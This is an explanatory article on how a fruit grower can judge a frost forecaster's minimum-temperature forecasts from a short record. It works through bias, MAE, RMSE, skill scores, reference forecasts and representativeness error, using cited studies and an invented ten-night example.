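# Judging a temperature forecaster at one place from a short track record

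## What verifying a temperature forecast involves

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened and summarizing how well they agree in numbers called scores. Weather services began issuing forecasts in the 1850s, but Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Forecast Verification*, date the first formal checks to the 1880s. Most national services now score their own forecasts. A fruit grower faces the same task on a much smaller scale. The grower has forecasts and thermometer readings from one orchard for ten nights, or perhaps two springs, and must decide whether to rely on the forecaster the next time a cold night threatens.

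Many growers have to do this checking themselves. In the United States, the National Weather Service issued special fruit-frost forecasts for several decades but dropped them in the late 1980s. Growers then had to hire private forecasters or develop their own methods, according to *Frost forecasting and monitoring*, a chapter in the 2005 frost handbook of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A private forecast may come without a trustworthy track record. A survey of commercial weather forecasting in the UK by Mailier and colleagues (2008), cited by Jolliffe and Stephenson, found "significant deficiencies" in how providers assessed and reported the quality of their forecasts.

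### The record

Verifying a temperature forecast requires a list of forecast-observation pairs, each containing a forecast value and the matching measurement. For frost, the value is the night's minimum air temperature, which usually occurs around sunrise on a clear night. Each pair also has a lead time, the time between when the forecast is issued and when it applies. A forecast issued at 6 p.m. for 6 a.m. the next day has a lead time of twelve hours. Forecasts made three days ahead belong in a separate list, because a forecaster who does well overnight may do much worse at that range.

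The error is the forecast minus the observation. If the forecast was −1.0 °C and the thermometer fell to −2.5 °C, the error is +1.5 °C. A positive error means the forecast was too warm, which is the dangerous direction for frost. The bias is the average error, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The two can differ greatly. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) gives the example of a forecaster who is 20 degrees too warm five times and 20 degrees too cold five times. The bias is zero, as it would be for ten perfect forecasts, but the MAE is 20 degrees.

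Some forecasts are too vague to yield a pair. Jolliffe and Stephenson give "turning milder later" as an example of wording that nobody can score objectively, and "a touch of frost in sheltered spots" has the same defect. Gaps in the list also matter if they follow a pattern. If a grower writes down only the nights when something went wrong, the record will make any forecaster look bad.

### Accuracy, skill and value

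People may mean different things when they call a forecast good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three meanings: consistency, the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement; quality, the match between forecasts and observations; and value, the benefit decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

A grower mostly can't check consistency, since only the forecaster knows what the forecaster believed, but a lack of it can still affect the record. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a specialist group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, notes that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it is costly. A frost forecaster who lowers every minimum by a degree to be safe will show a cold bias that does not come from misreading the weather.

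The two aspects of forecast quality that matter most here are accuracy and skill. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to the observations, and one measure of it is the mean absolute error (MAE). Skill is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast that anyone could make. The usual references are climatology, which is the long-term average for the date, and persistence, which repeats last night's value. A skill score gives the share of the reference forecast's error that the real forecast removes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. The comparison is necessary because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. An MAE of 1.5 °C would be impressive where the minimum temperature swings by ten degrees from night to night, but poor where it barely changes.

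Brooks and Doswell scored 590 forecasts of the daily high for Oklahoma City, made in 1993 and 1994 for 12 to 24 hours ahead. The human forecasters had an MAE of 2.80 °F (about 1.6 °C), against 6.62 °F (3.7 °C) for persistence, which gives a skill score of about 0.58. But the forecasters could also see two automated forecasts, and the plain average of those two had an MAE of 3.04 °F. Measured against that average, the human forecasters had a skill score of only 0.08. A skill score therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference forecast it uses. Forecasting a night minimum is a different problem from forecasting these afternoon highs, but the same point about references applies.

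When an event is rare, a forecaster with no skill can still get a high score. In the spring of 1884 an American forecaster, Finley, issued 2,803 forecasts of tornado or no tornado, and 96.6% of them were correct. As Jolliffe and Stephenson recount, forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. A forecaster who predicted no frost every night through a mild spring could score similarly well.

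A forecast's value depends on the user as well as the forecast. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value through the decisions they influence. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but little use. The same temperature forecast can also suit one user and fail another. Electricity demand varies smoothly with temperature, so a small error does an electricity company little harm. A roads authority mainly needs to know whether the temperature will cross the point at which it should treat the roads, and a grower's needs are much closer to the roads authority's than to the electricity company's.

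Measuring a forecast's value also requires a baseline. For the grower, the baseline is protecting the crop either every night or never, whichever works better without a forecast.

Katz, Murphy and Winkler (1982), whose results FAO summarises, studied temperature forecasts for orchards in the Yakima Valley in Washington State. They put the typical error in the night's minimum (its standard deviation) at 3.6 °C for a grower with only climate records and 2.1 °C for a grower with the National Weather Service forecasts of the 1970s, so the forecasts removed about two-fifths of the error. In their decision model, the forecasts were worth 34% of the total value of production for apples, 27% for pears and 22% for peaches. Perfect forecasts would have raised those figures to 52%, 42% and 45%. The forecasts were equally accurate and skilful for all three crops, but their value differed, and peach growers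 gained the least from them and stood to gain the most from better ones. Because the percentages come from a model of one valley half a century ago, the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

### The score and the forecaster

A score describes the nights in the record, but the grower cares about future nights. Nobody can observe the score that the same forecaster would have in the long run, at this site and lead time, if nothing about the forecasts or the climate changed. The difference between that long-run score and the score in the record is the sampling error. One night with an error of 6 °C adds 0.6 °C to the MAE of a ten-night record, and whether that night fell inside the ten or just after them is largely luck. The same night adds 0.06 °C to the MAE of a hundred-night record.

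Mason (2008) builds his review, *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, around two questions about any forecast score: is it good, and does it indicate how good later forecasts will be? The grower needs a yes to both. A low MAE over ten nights may answer only the first because, as Mason stresses, a few forecasts can easily score well by chance, while a large number will probably score well only if the forecasts are good.

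Even thirty forecasts can be too few to show whether a forecaster has skill. Mason gives the example of forecasts of January–March rainfall in Brisbane from 1971 to 2000. Their correlation with the observed rainfall was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. The 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the long-run value in 95% of repetitions, ran from −0.13 to 0.63. Because this interval includes 0, forecasts with no skill could have produced that record. Rainfall three months ahead is much harder to forecast than tomorrow's minimum temperature, so the width of this interval does not apply to the grower's case, but the reasoning does.

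A long record can make it almost certain that a forecaster has some skill without showing that the forecaster has much. Mason illustrates this with a slightly rounded version of Finley's tornado figures. The chance that random guessing would have caught as many tornadoes is about 1 in 10³², so Finley's forecasts almost certainly had some skill compared with guessing. Yet never forecasting a tornado would have produced more correct forecasts.

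A score can also mislead if the test was unfair, however many nights it covers. A common mistake is to judge a method on the same data used to build it. This inflates the score, an effect Jolliffe and Stephenson call artificial skill. Suppose a grower finds that last spring's forecasts ran 1 °C too warm for the orchard, subtracts 1 °C from each, and then scores the corrected forecasts on the same nights. The correction is certain to remove the bias on those nights, so only new nights can show whether it works. The same caution applies to hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with a present-day model from data available before those dates. They can supply years of cases quickly, but their designers already knew how those years turned out.

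### Frost and the cost of protection

FAO defines a frost as an air temperature of 0 °C or lower, measured in a weather shelter between 1.25 and 2.0 metres above the soil. The common kind is the radiation frost, which forms on clear, calm nights. The ground radiates more heat to the sky than it receives and chills the air just above it. Without wind to mix the air, the coldest layer stays at the bottom and temperature rises with height, usually up to between 9 and 60 metres. This is called an inversion. An advection frost occurs when wind brings in a cold air mass, and it has no inversion. A record made up of calm nights therefore gives little evidence of how well a forecaster predicts temperatures on windy nights.

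On a radiation night, most of the cooling happens in a few hours around sunset. In one walnut orchard in northern California, the temperature fell about 10 °C in the first hour after the ground began losing more heat than it gained. After the early evening, it fell by less than 1 °C an hour until sunrise. At that slower rate, if the forecast minimum is off by 1 °C, the air may reach a damaging temperature an hour or more earlier or later than expected, or the forecast may be wrong about whether it reaches that temperature at all.

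The damaging level is usually below 0 °C, and it moves. Growers call it the critical temperature, the temperature at which a given share of the buds, flowers or small fruits will die. Researchers mostly find it by cooling plant material in a chamber, holding it at a set temperature for 30 minutes and counting the damage. As buds open they lose their resistance to cold. Snyder, de Melo-Abreu and Matulich (2005), in *Frost Protection*, give the example of a crop whose critical temperature is −7 °C at early bud break and −2 °C at the small-fruit stage about a month later. The Alabama Cooperative Extension System's *Principles of Freeze Protection for Fruit Crops* lists values for apples, converted here from Fahrenheit:

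| Apple bud stage | Kills 10% of buds | Kills 90% of buds |
|---|---|---|
| Silver tip | −9.4 °C | −16.7 °C |
| Green tip | −7.8 °C | −12.2 °C |
| Tight cluster | −2.8 °C | −6.1 °C |
| Bloom | −2.2 °C | −3.9 °C |

The temperatures that cause light damage and near-total loss are more than 7 °C apart at silver tip but only 1.7 °C apart at bloom. The gap at bloom is smaller than the typical error of the 1970s Yakima forecasts, so the same forecast error leads to far more damage during bloom than in the weeks before.

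These thresholds are approximate. Penn State Extension's *Orchard Frost* points out that resistance varies between orchards and even within a single tree. Buds and flowers also tend to be colder than the air around them, so FAO advises growers to start protecting at a higher air temperature than the tables show.

On the night of a frost, growers can protect crops with sprinklers, wind machines or heaters. Sprinkler water releases heat as it freezes, and wind machines mix warmer air down from the inversion. All three methods cost money each time they run. FAO describes an installation of 100 heaters per hectare that together burn 285 litres of fuel an hour. A grower can expect heaters to warm the lowest three metres of air by about 1 °C on average.

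A frost that was not forecast (a miss) can destroy the crop, and a forecast frost that does not occur (a false alarm) wastes a night of fuel, water and labour. The number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents.

### Three questions for one record

The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends putting error bounds on scores, especially when events are rare, when the data vary a lot, or when the aim is to find out whether one forecast is better than another. A grower's record can easily meet all three conditions. How much they limit the record's usefulness depends on what the grower wants to know. "Can I rely on this forecaster?" combines three questions that need different amounts of data.

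To judge whether a forecaster is biased at one site, we estimate its average signed error there. Every night with both a forecast and a reading counts toward that average, whether or not there was frost. However, the bias on mild, cloudy nights may differ from the bias on the clear, calm nights that bring frost.

Judging whether one forecaster is better than another means estimating the difference between their scores, which may be small compared with either forecaster's errors. For a fair comparison, both must have forecast the same nights. Mason recommends computing the uncertainty of the difference itself, which is more likely to detect a real difference than comparing two scores that each have their own uncertainty.

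A grower could know a forecaster's bias exactly, and know which of two forecasters is better, and still be unable to say whether a forecaster is good enough for a particular decision. That depends on how the forecaster performs on nights when the minimum comes close to the critical temperature, and on what a miss and a false alarm would each cost in that orchard at that stage of bloom. On most nights in a typical record, the minimum is far from that temperature.

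## How temperature errors are scored

The usual scores for a temperature forecast all combine the same list of errors in different ways. The invented record below gives minimum temperatures in °C for ten spring nights in one orchard. Nights 3, 4, 7 and 8 had frost by FAO's definition.

| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
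| Observed | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Error | +1.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

### The standard measures

In the formulas, f is a forecast, x is the matching observation, n is the number of nights, and Σ means a sum over all nights. The standard deviations of the forecasts and observations are s_f and s_x.

| Measure | Formula | Invented record |
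|---|---|---|
| Bias | Σ(f − x) / n | 5.0 / 10 = +0.5 °C |
| MAE | Σ abs(f − x) / n | 11.0 / 10 = 1.1 °C |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Σ(f − x)² / n | 15.5 / 10 = 1.55 |
| RMSE | square root of the MSE | 1.24 °C |
| Correlation | covariance of f and x / (s_f × s_x) | 4.235 / (1.81 × 2.55) = 0.92 |
| Skill score | 1 − MSE / MSE of the reference | 1 − 1.55 / 7.00 = 0.78 |

The forecasts were half a degree too warm on average, and a typical error was a little over one degree. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is larger than the MAE because squaring gives bigger errors more weight. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* states that the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. Here the squared RMSE is 1.21 + 0.34 = 1.55. The RMSE and MAE are equal only if every error is the same size.

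Brooks and Doswell compare a forecaster who is wrong by 1 degree ten times with one who is perfect nine times and wrong by 10 degrees once. Both have an MAE of 1 degree, but their RMSEs are 1 and 3.16 degrees. The Joint Working Group's verification guide gives a less extreme example, in which ten days of temperature forecasts have an MAE of 2.8 °C and an RMSE of 3.2 °C. The first day's forecast was 6 °C too warm, which accounts for 21% of the total absolute error but 36% of the total squared error.

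Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. RMSE suits normally distributed errors, and MAE suits errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more very large errors. Ten nights are too few to tell which shape a forecaster's errors have, so it makes sense to report both measures.

Correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, whatever line that is. If the forecaster had forecast every minimum 5 °C warmer, the correlation would still be 0.92, but the forecasts would be useless without correction. A high correlation with a large bias suggests that a simple correction could help.

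### The reference behind a skill score

The skill score for the invented record compares its forecasts with a climatological forecast of 2.0 °C for every night. That benchmark has an MSE of 7.00, and the forecasts' MSE is 78% lower, so their skill score is 0.78. With absolute error instead, the skill score is 1 − 1.1 / 2.4 = 0.54. A provider could therefore advertise the same forecasts as having "78% skill" or "54% skill", depending on the error measure.

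The skill score changes again when persistence is the reference forecast. Persistence needs a previous night, so the comparison covers nights 2 to 10. On those nine nights, the forecaster's skill score on squared error is 0.91 against persistence and 0.79 against climatology. Persistence did badly because the minima varied widely from night to night, and a single jump of 8 °C between nights 8 and 9 accounts for 41% of its squared error. The CAWCR guide warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples. One reason is that luck affects the reference forecast's error as well as the forecaster's.

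Which of the two simple references is harder to beat depends on how strongly one night resembles the next. Let s² be the variance of the minima around their climatological average, and r₁ the correlation between the minima on successive nights. In the long run:

- climatology has an MSE of s²;
- persistence has an MSE of 2s²(1 − r₁), so it beats climatology when r₁ is above 0.5;
- a blend, which adds r₁ times last night's departure from average to the climatological value, has an MSE of s²(1 − r₁²), which is never worse than either.

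Suppose r₁ is 0.5 and a forecaster's MSE is half of s². The skill score is 0.50 against either climatology or persistence, but 0.33 against the blend. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes that meteorologists had known of the blend's advantage for about thirty years, but that this had little effect on how they verified forecasts.

A climatological reference can also be too easy to beat if it doesn't vary with the date. If a grower uses one average for all nights from March to May, the forecaster gets credit for knowing that May is warmer than March. The reference for each night should be the average for that date.

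### What each score rewards

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that cloud will persist and hold the minimum at +2 °C, and a 40% chance that the sky will clear and let it fall to −3 °C. The forecaster may issue only one number. The best choice depends on how the grower will score it:

| Forecast issued | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected quantile score (level 0.25) | Chance of being within 2 °C |
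|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 °C | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0 °C | 2.4 | 6.0 | 1.20 | 60% |
| −3 °C | 3.0 | 15.0 | 0.75 | 40% |

Absolute error favours +2 °C, the median of the forecaster's distribution, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Squared error favours 0 °C, the mean, even though the forecaster is sure that the minimum will not be 0 °C. These results are general, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which single number is the best forecast under each common score. The mean and median are equal when the distribution is symmetric, so the choice between these two scores doesn't change the best forecast, but it can matter on a night that may or may not cloud over.

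The quantile score penalizes warm and cold errors differently. At level α, the penalty is 1 − α for each degree the forecast is too warm and α for each degree it is too cold. With α at 0.25, the score penalizes a warm error three times as heavily as a cold one of the same size. The best forecast is then the temperature that the minimum has a 25% chance of reaching or falling below, here −3 °C. This forecast is deliberately cautious, which may suit someone who fears an unforecast frost.

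For the ten nights, the quantile score can distinguish between two sets of forecasts with the same MAE and RMSE. If the forecaster had lowered every forecast minimum by 1 °C, the bias would have gone from +0.5 to −0.5 °C, but the MAE would have stayed at 1.1 °C and the RMSE at 1.24 °C. The average quantile score at level 0.25 would have improved from 0.675 to 0.425, because the large errors would no longer have been on the warm side.

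A mismatch between the forecast and the score can even put a poor forecaster ahead. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very erratic asset price. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and always issued the true mean. Another always issued 0.05. The second forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because most values were small but a few were very large, which pulled the mean well above the median. The first had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. An informed forecaster who issued the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86.

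Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a specific quantity such as the mean or a stated quantile. A grower buying forecasts can at least ask whether the forecast minimum is a middle estimate or a cautious one. Meteorologists mostly use squared error. Of the 63 papers with forecast scores that Gneiting counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error.

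### Counting forecasts within two degrees

Many published accuracy figures are simpler than any of these scores. The Met Office (2026), the UK's national weather service, calls a temperature forecast accurate if it is within 2 °C of the observation. At about 120 UK sites in spring 2026, 86% of forecasts of the minimum were accurate at one day's lead time and 59% at five days. The previous winter, the figures were 83% and 58% (Met Office, 2026). Forecasts of the daytime maximum were accurate more often at one day, 95% in spring and 96% in winter, so accuracy for daytime highs is a poor guide to how well the same service forecasts frost.

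The share of forecasts within 2 °C is easy to understand, and one wild error cannot dominate it. But it leaves out most of what a grower needs. An error of 2.1 °C counts the same as one of 9 °C, and an error of 0.1 °C the same as one of 1.9 °C. It also omits the direction of the errors, so although about one forecast minimum in seven was off by more than 2 °C in spring 2026, the published percentage does not show how many of those were too warm. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 86% within 2 °C would correspond to an RMSE of about 1.4 °C, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell whether they were.

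All ten forecasts in the invented record are within 2 °C of the observed temperature, so the forecaster scores 100%. Night 3 counts as a success, although the forecast was +0.5 °C and the temperature fell to −1.5 °C. Two errors are exactly 2.0 °C, so the score would drop to 80% if "within" excluded the limit. Brooks and Doswell found a similar ambiguity in the US National Weather Service's manual, whose instructions for tabulating errors in 5 °F bins didn't make clear where each bin began and ended.

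Tolerance counts also give forecasters an odd incentive to forecast the midpoint of whichever tolerance band is most likely to contain the outcome. In the cloud example, any forecast from 0 to +4 °C has the same 60% chance of success, so the forecaster has no reason to lean towards the cold side of that range.

### Scores for probability forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure whether a night will be cloudy or clear can give probabilities instead of a single temperature. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if frost occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost scores 0.49 if frost comes and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, a good average is easy to get when the event is rare. If frost comes on one night in twenty, always forecasting 0%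 gives an average of 0.05. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of temperatures. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes it as adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as the chance of falling to −2 °C or below, to −1.9 °C or below, and so on. Many such forecasts come from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions or settings. *How Metrics Are Computed*, the method page of an online scorecard that checks models against weather stations, calculates an ensemble's CRPS as the average distance between the runs and the observation, minus half the average distance between the runs. For a forecast with a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the average CRPS of a probability forecast can be compared directly with the MAE of an ordinary one, in degrees.

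### Splitting the squared error

*Mean squared error, deconstructed* makes the point that the MSE gives little insight into which aspects of a model's performance are good or bad. Splitting it into parts helps. Each error is the sum of the bias and a remainder, and the remainder is the forecast's departure from the average forecast minus the observation's departure from the average observation. When the errors are squared and averaged, the products of bias and remainder cancel, because the remainders average zero. Expanding the square of the remainder leaves:

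MSE = bias² + variance of forecasts + variance of observations − 2 × covariance

For the ten nights, this is 0.25 + 3.26 + 6.51 − 8.47 = 1.55. The bias contributes only 0.25. The variance terms show that the forecasts varied less than the observed minima, with a standard deviation of 1.81 °C compared with 2.55 °C.

Forecasts normally vary somewhat less than observations. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) show in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that, for a given correlation r, the MSE is lowest when the standard deviation of the forecasts is r times that of the observations. A forecaster who cannot foresee every swing therefore minimises squared error by forecasting smaller swings. In the invented record, the optimal standard deviation is 0.92 × 2.55 = 2.35 °C. The forecasts' standard deviation is 1.81 °C, well below that, so they vary too little even under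 a score that favours smaller swings.

Rearranging the split shows how much of the error a simple correction could remove:

MSE = bias² + (s_f − r × s_x)² + s_x²(1 − r²)

The three terms are 0.25, 0.29 and 1.01. Multiplying each forecast by 1.30 and subtracting 1.04 °C would remove the first two terms but not the third, which no straight-line correction can reduce. A forecast of +0.5 °C would become −0.4 °C. Part of the gain would be artificial skill, because the correction was fitted to these same nights.

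The same arithmetic affects AI weather models, because developers usually train them to minimize squared error. Subich and colleagues found that one such model, GraphCast, weakened fine-scale weather features that it could not predict well. For example, its forecast of a 2022 storm three and a half days ahead was too weak and too smooth. The researchers retrained the model with a modified score that judges the amount of variation and its position separately, and the smallest features it represented realistically went from about 1,250 km across to about 160 km. These results concern weather maps, so they don't show that AI forecasts of an orchard's minimum vary too little, but they are a good reason to compare the two standard deviations when the forecasts come from such a model.

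### Errors on the cold nights

Forecasts that vary too little tend to be too warm on cold nights and too cold on mild ones. If they also have a warm bias, the two errors add up on cold nights and partly cancel on mild ones. In the invented record, the mean error is about +1.1 °C on the four frost nights and +0.1 °C on the other six. A grower who saw only the overall bias of +0.5 °C would underestimate the error on frost nights by about half, and could not detect it from the correlation of 0.92 or the skill score of 0.78.

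This comparison can mislead because it sorts nights by what happened. The coldest nights are partly those that turned out colder for unforeseeable reasons, so even the best possible forecasts will tend to look too warm on them. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the same effect for high values, using 10,000 simulated cases in which the observations had a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who used all the available information had an MAE of 0.64, while an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts had an MAE of 2.51. But when they scored only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower MAE, 1.16 against 1.35. A grower who checks the forecasts only after a damaging frost therefore favours a forecaster who always predicts one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know they will be judged this way have an incentive to exaggerate.

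Sorting the nights by the forecast avoids the problem. In the invented record, the mean error is +1.1 °C for the five coldest forecasts and −0.1 °C for the five mildest. The warm error on cold nights therefore does not come only from how the nights were selected, though five nights are very few to base that on. This grouping is also more useful in the evening, when the grower knows the forecast but not yet the minimum.

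### What 590 forecasts showed

A longer record makes it possible to tabulate how often each forecast value went with each observed value, which statisticians call the joint distribution. Brooks and Doswell did this for their 590 forecasts of the daily high in Oklahoma City. They sorted the forecast and observed changes from the previous day into eleven bins, most 5 °F (2.8 °C) wide, and counted the days in each combination of bins.

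Judged by the summary scores, the human forecasters seemed to add little to the average of the two automated forecasts. Their RMSE was 3.80 °F against 4.04 °F, and they were within 5 °F on 87.3% of days against 86.1%. The table of counts shows that the humans were better at forecasting sharp cooling. The high fell by 18 °F (10 °C) or more on 30 days. The humans predicted a fall of that size on 21 of those days and the automated average on 16, so they missed 9 and 14 respectively. Neither gave a false alarm. A user would have had good reason to trust a forecast of a sharp fall, but less reason to rule one out when none was forecast.

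The average error on those 30 days was +3.5 °F for the humans and +6.1 °F for the automated average. Both errors are partly a result of selecting days by their outcome. The humans' advantage is harder to attribute to that selection, because they also had the lower error over all 590 days, unlike the extremist in the simulation. On 8 February 1994 the high fell by 18 °F. The humans had forecast a fall of 9 °F, and the automated average a rise of 2 °F.

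On the 139 days with moderate cooling (3 to 17 °F), the ranking reversed, with an MAE of 3.44 °F for the humans and 3.19 °F for the automated average. Brooks and Doswell traced this to the humans' overall warm bias of 0.49 °F. When they subtracted it from every forecast, the humans' MAE on those days fell to 3.19 °F, matching the automated average. The bias had helped the humans on the 219 days with moderate warming. Without it, their MAE on those days rose from 2.64 to 2.86 °F, still better than the automated average's 3.01 °F.

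One of the two automated forecasts had a bias of −0.62 °F, meaning it was slightly too cold on average. Most of its small errors were too cold, but 11 of its 14 errors larger than 10 °F were too warm. It forecast a cooling of about 5 °F on 134 days, and on 71 of those the temperature hardly changed. Adding 0.62 °F to every forecast would have removed the bias but barely changed either pattern.

This kind of detail takes a lot of data. Even with eleven bins, the table for one forecaster has 120 independent entries, and with one-degree steps it would have had 5,328. Brooks and Doswell had only 12 days of extreme warming, and they warned that the ranking on those days might be due to the small sample. A grower with ten nights can't fill such a table, but can plot the forecasts against the observations and look at each point, especially those where the forecast was close to the critical temperature.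 The CAWCR guide recommends looking at the data this way when there are only a few forecasts, but warns that the eye is easily biased.

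## Why the forecast, the station and the orchard differ

A grower's record can include errors that are not the forecaster's fault. The forecast may describe the average over many square kilometres, while the thermometer measures the air at one point and the crop stands in a nearby hollow. Meteorologists call this mismatch representativeness error. A correction can remove the part that is the same every night. The rest changes with the weather and is largest in the conditions that bring radiation frost.

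### How a forecast for one place is made

Most forecasts of the night's minimum temperature begin with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into grid cells, often several kilometres wide. A series of adjustments then brings the model's figure closer to the minimum at the orchard. The invented example below adjusts one night's forecast first for a station 90 m lower than the average terrain in its cell, and then for an orchard in a low spot nearby.

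| Step | Forecast minimum | Error that repeats | Error that varies from night to night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell | +3.0 °C at 10 m, −1.0 °C at the ground | The site is not typical of its cell | Wrong cloud or wind |
| Interpolation to 2 m | +1.0 °C | Weighting unsuited to the site | Wrong strength of inversion |
| Height adjustment (+0.5 °C) | +1.5 °C | Wrong terrain height | Temperature may rise with height instead of falling |
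| Correction to the station (−1.0 °C) | +0.5 °C | Bias has changed since the correction was fitted | Weather unlike that of the fitting period |
| Grower's offset (−0.5 °C) | 0.0 °C | Wrong average offset | More or less cold air than usual collects in the low spot |

A cell has one temperature, even if it contains hills and hollows. *How Metrics Are Computed* gives the example of a station in the upland corner of a cell, where it will systematically read cooler than the cell's average. Neighbouring places may also share a grid point. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes an inland and a coastal location whose forecasts come from the same point, so the forecasts cannot show how the two differ.

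ECMWF calculates the temperature at thermometer height by interpolating between the surface and the model's lowest level, about 10 m up. On a frost night the temperature rises quickly with height over those few metres, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each of the two values gets. That weight varies with the stability of the air, and ECMWF's *Improved two metre temperature forecasts in the 2024 upgrade* describes a change to the interpolation formula.

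The height adjustment assumes that air gets colder with altitude. ECMWF uses a rate of 5.5 °C per kilometre, which, according to ECMWF's *Assimilation of 2m temperature*, fits the data slightly better than the standard 6.5 °C. For a site 90 m below the model's terrain, the choice of rate changes the forecast by less than 0.1 °C. The direction of the adjustment matters much more, because in an inversion the lower site is colder and the adjustment warms a forecast that it should cool. On average, stations sit slightly lower than the model's terrain because they are more likely to be in valleys, and many orchards probably sit lower too.

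The next step is a statistical correction, often a straight-line fit between past forecasts and the station's readings. It corrects for the repeating errors of the earlier steps, whatever caused them. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes that corrections fitted to a single location generally work better than regional ones if the training period is long enough.

Growers made the last adjustment themselves. *WA State Fruit Frost Forecast Service History*, by Oswald, Holcomb and colleagues, describes how the US Weather Bureau set up a frost district. Its staff placed thermometers around the area to find the cold spots, then chose several sites as "key stations" and issued a forecast for each. In an example from FAO, a grower with a crop in a low spot might subtract 0.5 °C from the key-station forecast. Some growers fitted a regression of their own minimum temperatures on the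 station's. After the federal service ended, which Oswald and colleagues date to 1996 rather than the late 1980s, groups of farmers had private forecasters cover the same stations so that they could keep using their offsets.

Forecasts for a key station could be very good. In April and May 1966, 71% of the 52 forecasts for the Wenatchee station were exactly right and 88% were within 2 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit (1.1 °C). But a grower's results also depended on the offset between the station and the orchard. FAO considers offsets helpful for planning two or three days ahead, but expects measurements taken in or near the crop to give better predictions for the night itself.

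### Why clear, calm nights are the hardest

Hewson (2026), in *How can 2m temperature forecasts possibly go wrong?*, explains the difficulty in terms of energy. On a hot afternoon, rising air spreads the heat through a layer perhaps 7,000 m deep. On a clear, calm night, the cooling may reach only 30 m up. It therefore takes far less energy to change the minimum by 20 °C than to change the maximum by the same amount, and a small mistake about cloud or wind can cause a large temperature error. Hewson adds that the wind in ECMWF's physical model rarely drops to zero, which would tend to keep the air near the ground too well mixed.

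Minima also vary more from place to place than maxima do, because cold air drains into low ground and stays there if no wind removes it. Hewson describes an extreme case at Combe Noire, a bowl in France about 1.5 km long and 30 m deep. On 23 November 2025, forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead were 20–25 °C too warm there, including one from ECMWF's AI model, so the problem is not limited to physical models. Deep snow, high ground and very dry air all contributed. An orchard hollow in spring will differ from its surroundings by much less, but the mechanism is the same, and a 9 km grid cell cannot represent the separate temperature of a hollow that size.

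Published verification may leave out such places. Haiden's *Addressing biases in near-surface forecasts* excluded most stations on peaks and in small valleys to concentrate on areas that ECMWF's model could be expected to represent reasonably well. That makes sense for improving a model, but it removes many of the sites where frost forecasts are likely to be worst.

Haiden also found that the bias depended on cloud cover. Forecasts for winter nights in central Europe were too cold on average, but the bias was negligible when the sky was both forecast and observed to be nearly clear. A correction fitted to all of those nights would warm every forecast, making forecasts too warm on clear nights, when frost is most likely.

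### What the thermometer measures

The observation also has errors. A thermometer without a shelter responds to sunshine and nearby walls as well as to the air. ZAMG, then Austria's national weather service, spent eight years at Kremsmünster comparing a modern station with the historic one, whose unsheltered thermometer was in a window cage 6 m above the ground. From May to August, the average readings differed by 1.5–2.5 °C at some times of day.

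Sensor height matters most in an inversion, when one mounted too high usually reads too warm. French mountain stations measure temperature at about 7 m above snow-free ground instead of the standard 2 m. *On the proper use of screen-level temperature measurements* warns that confusing the two levels can lead to badly wrong conclusions about a model's bias.

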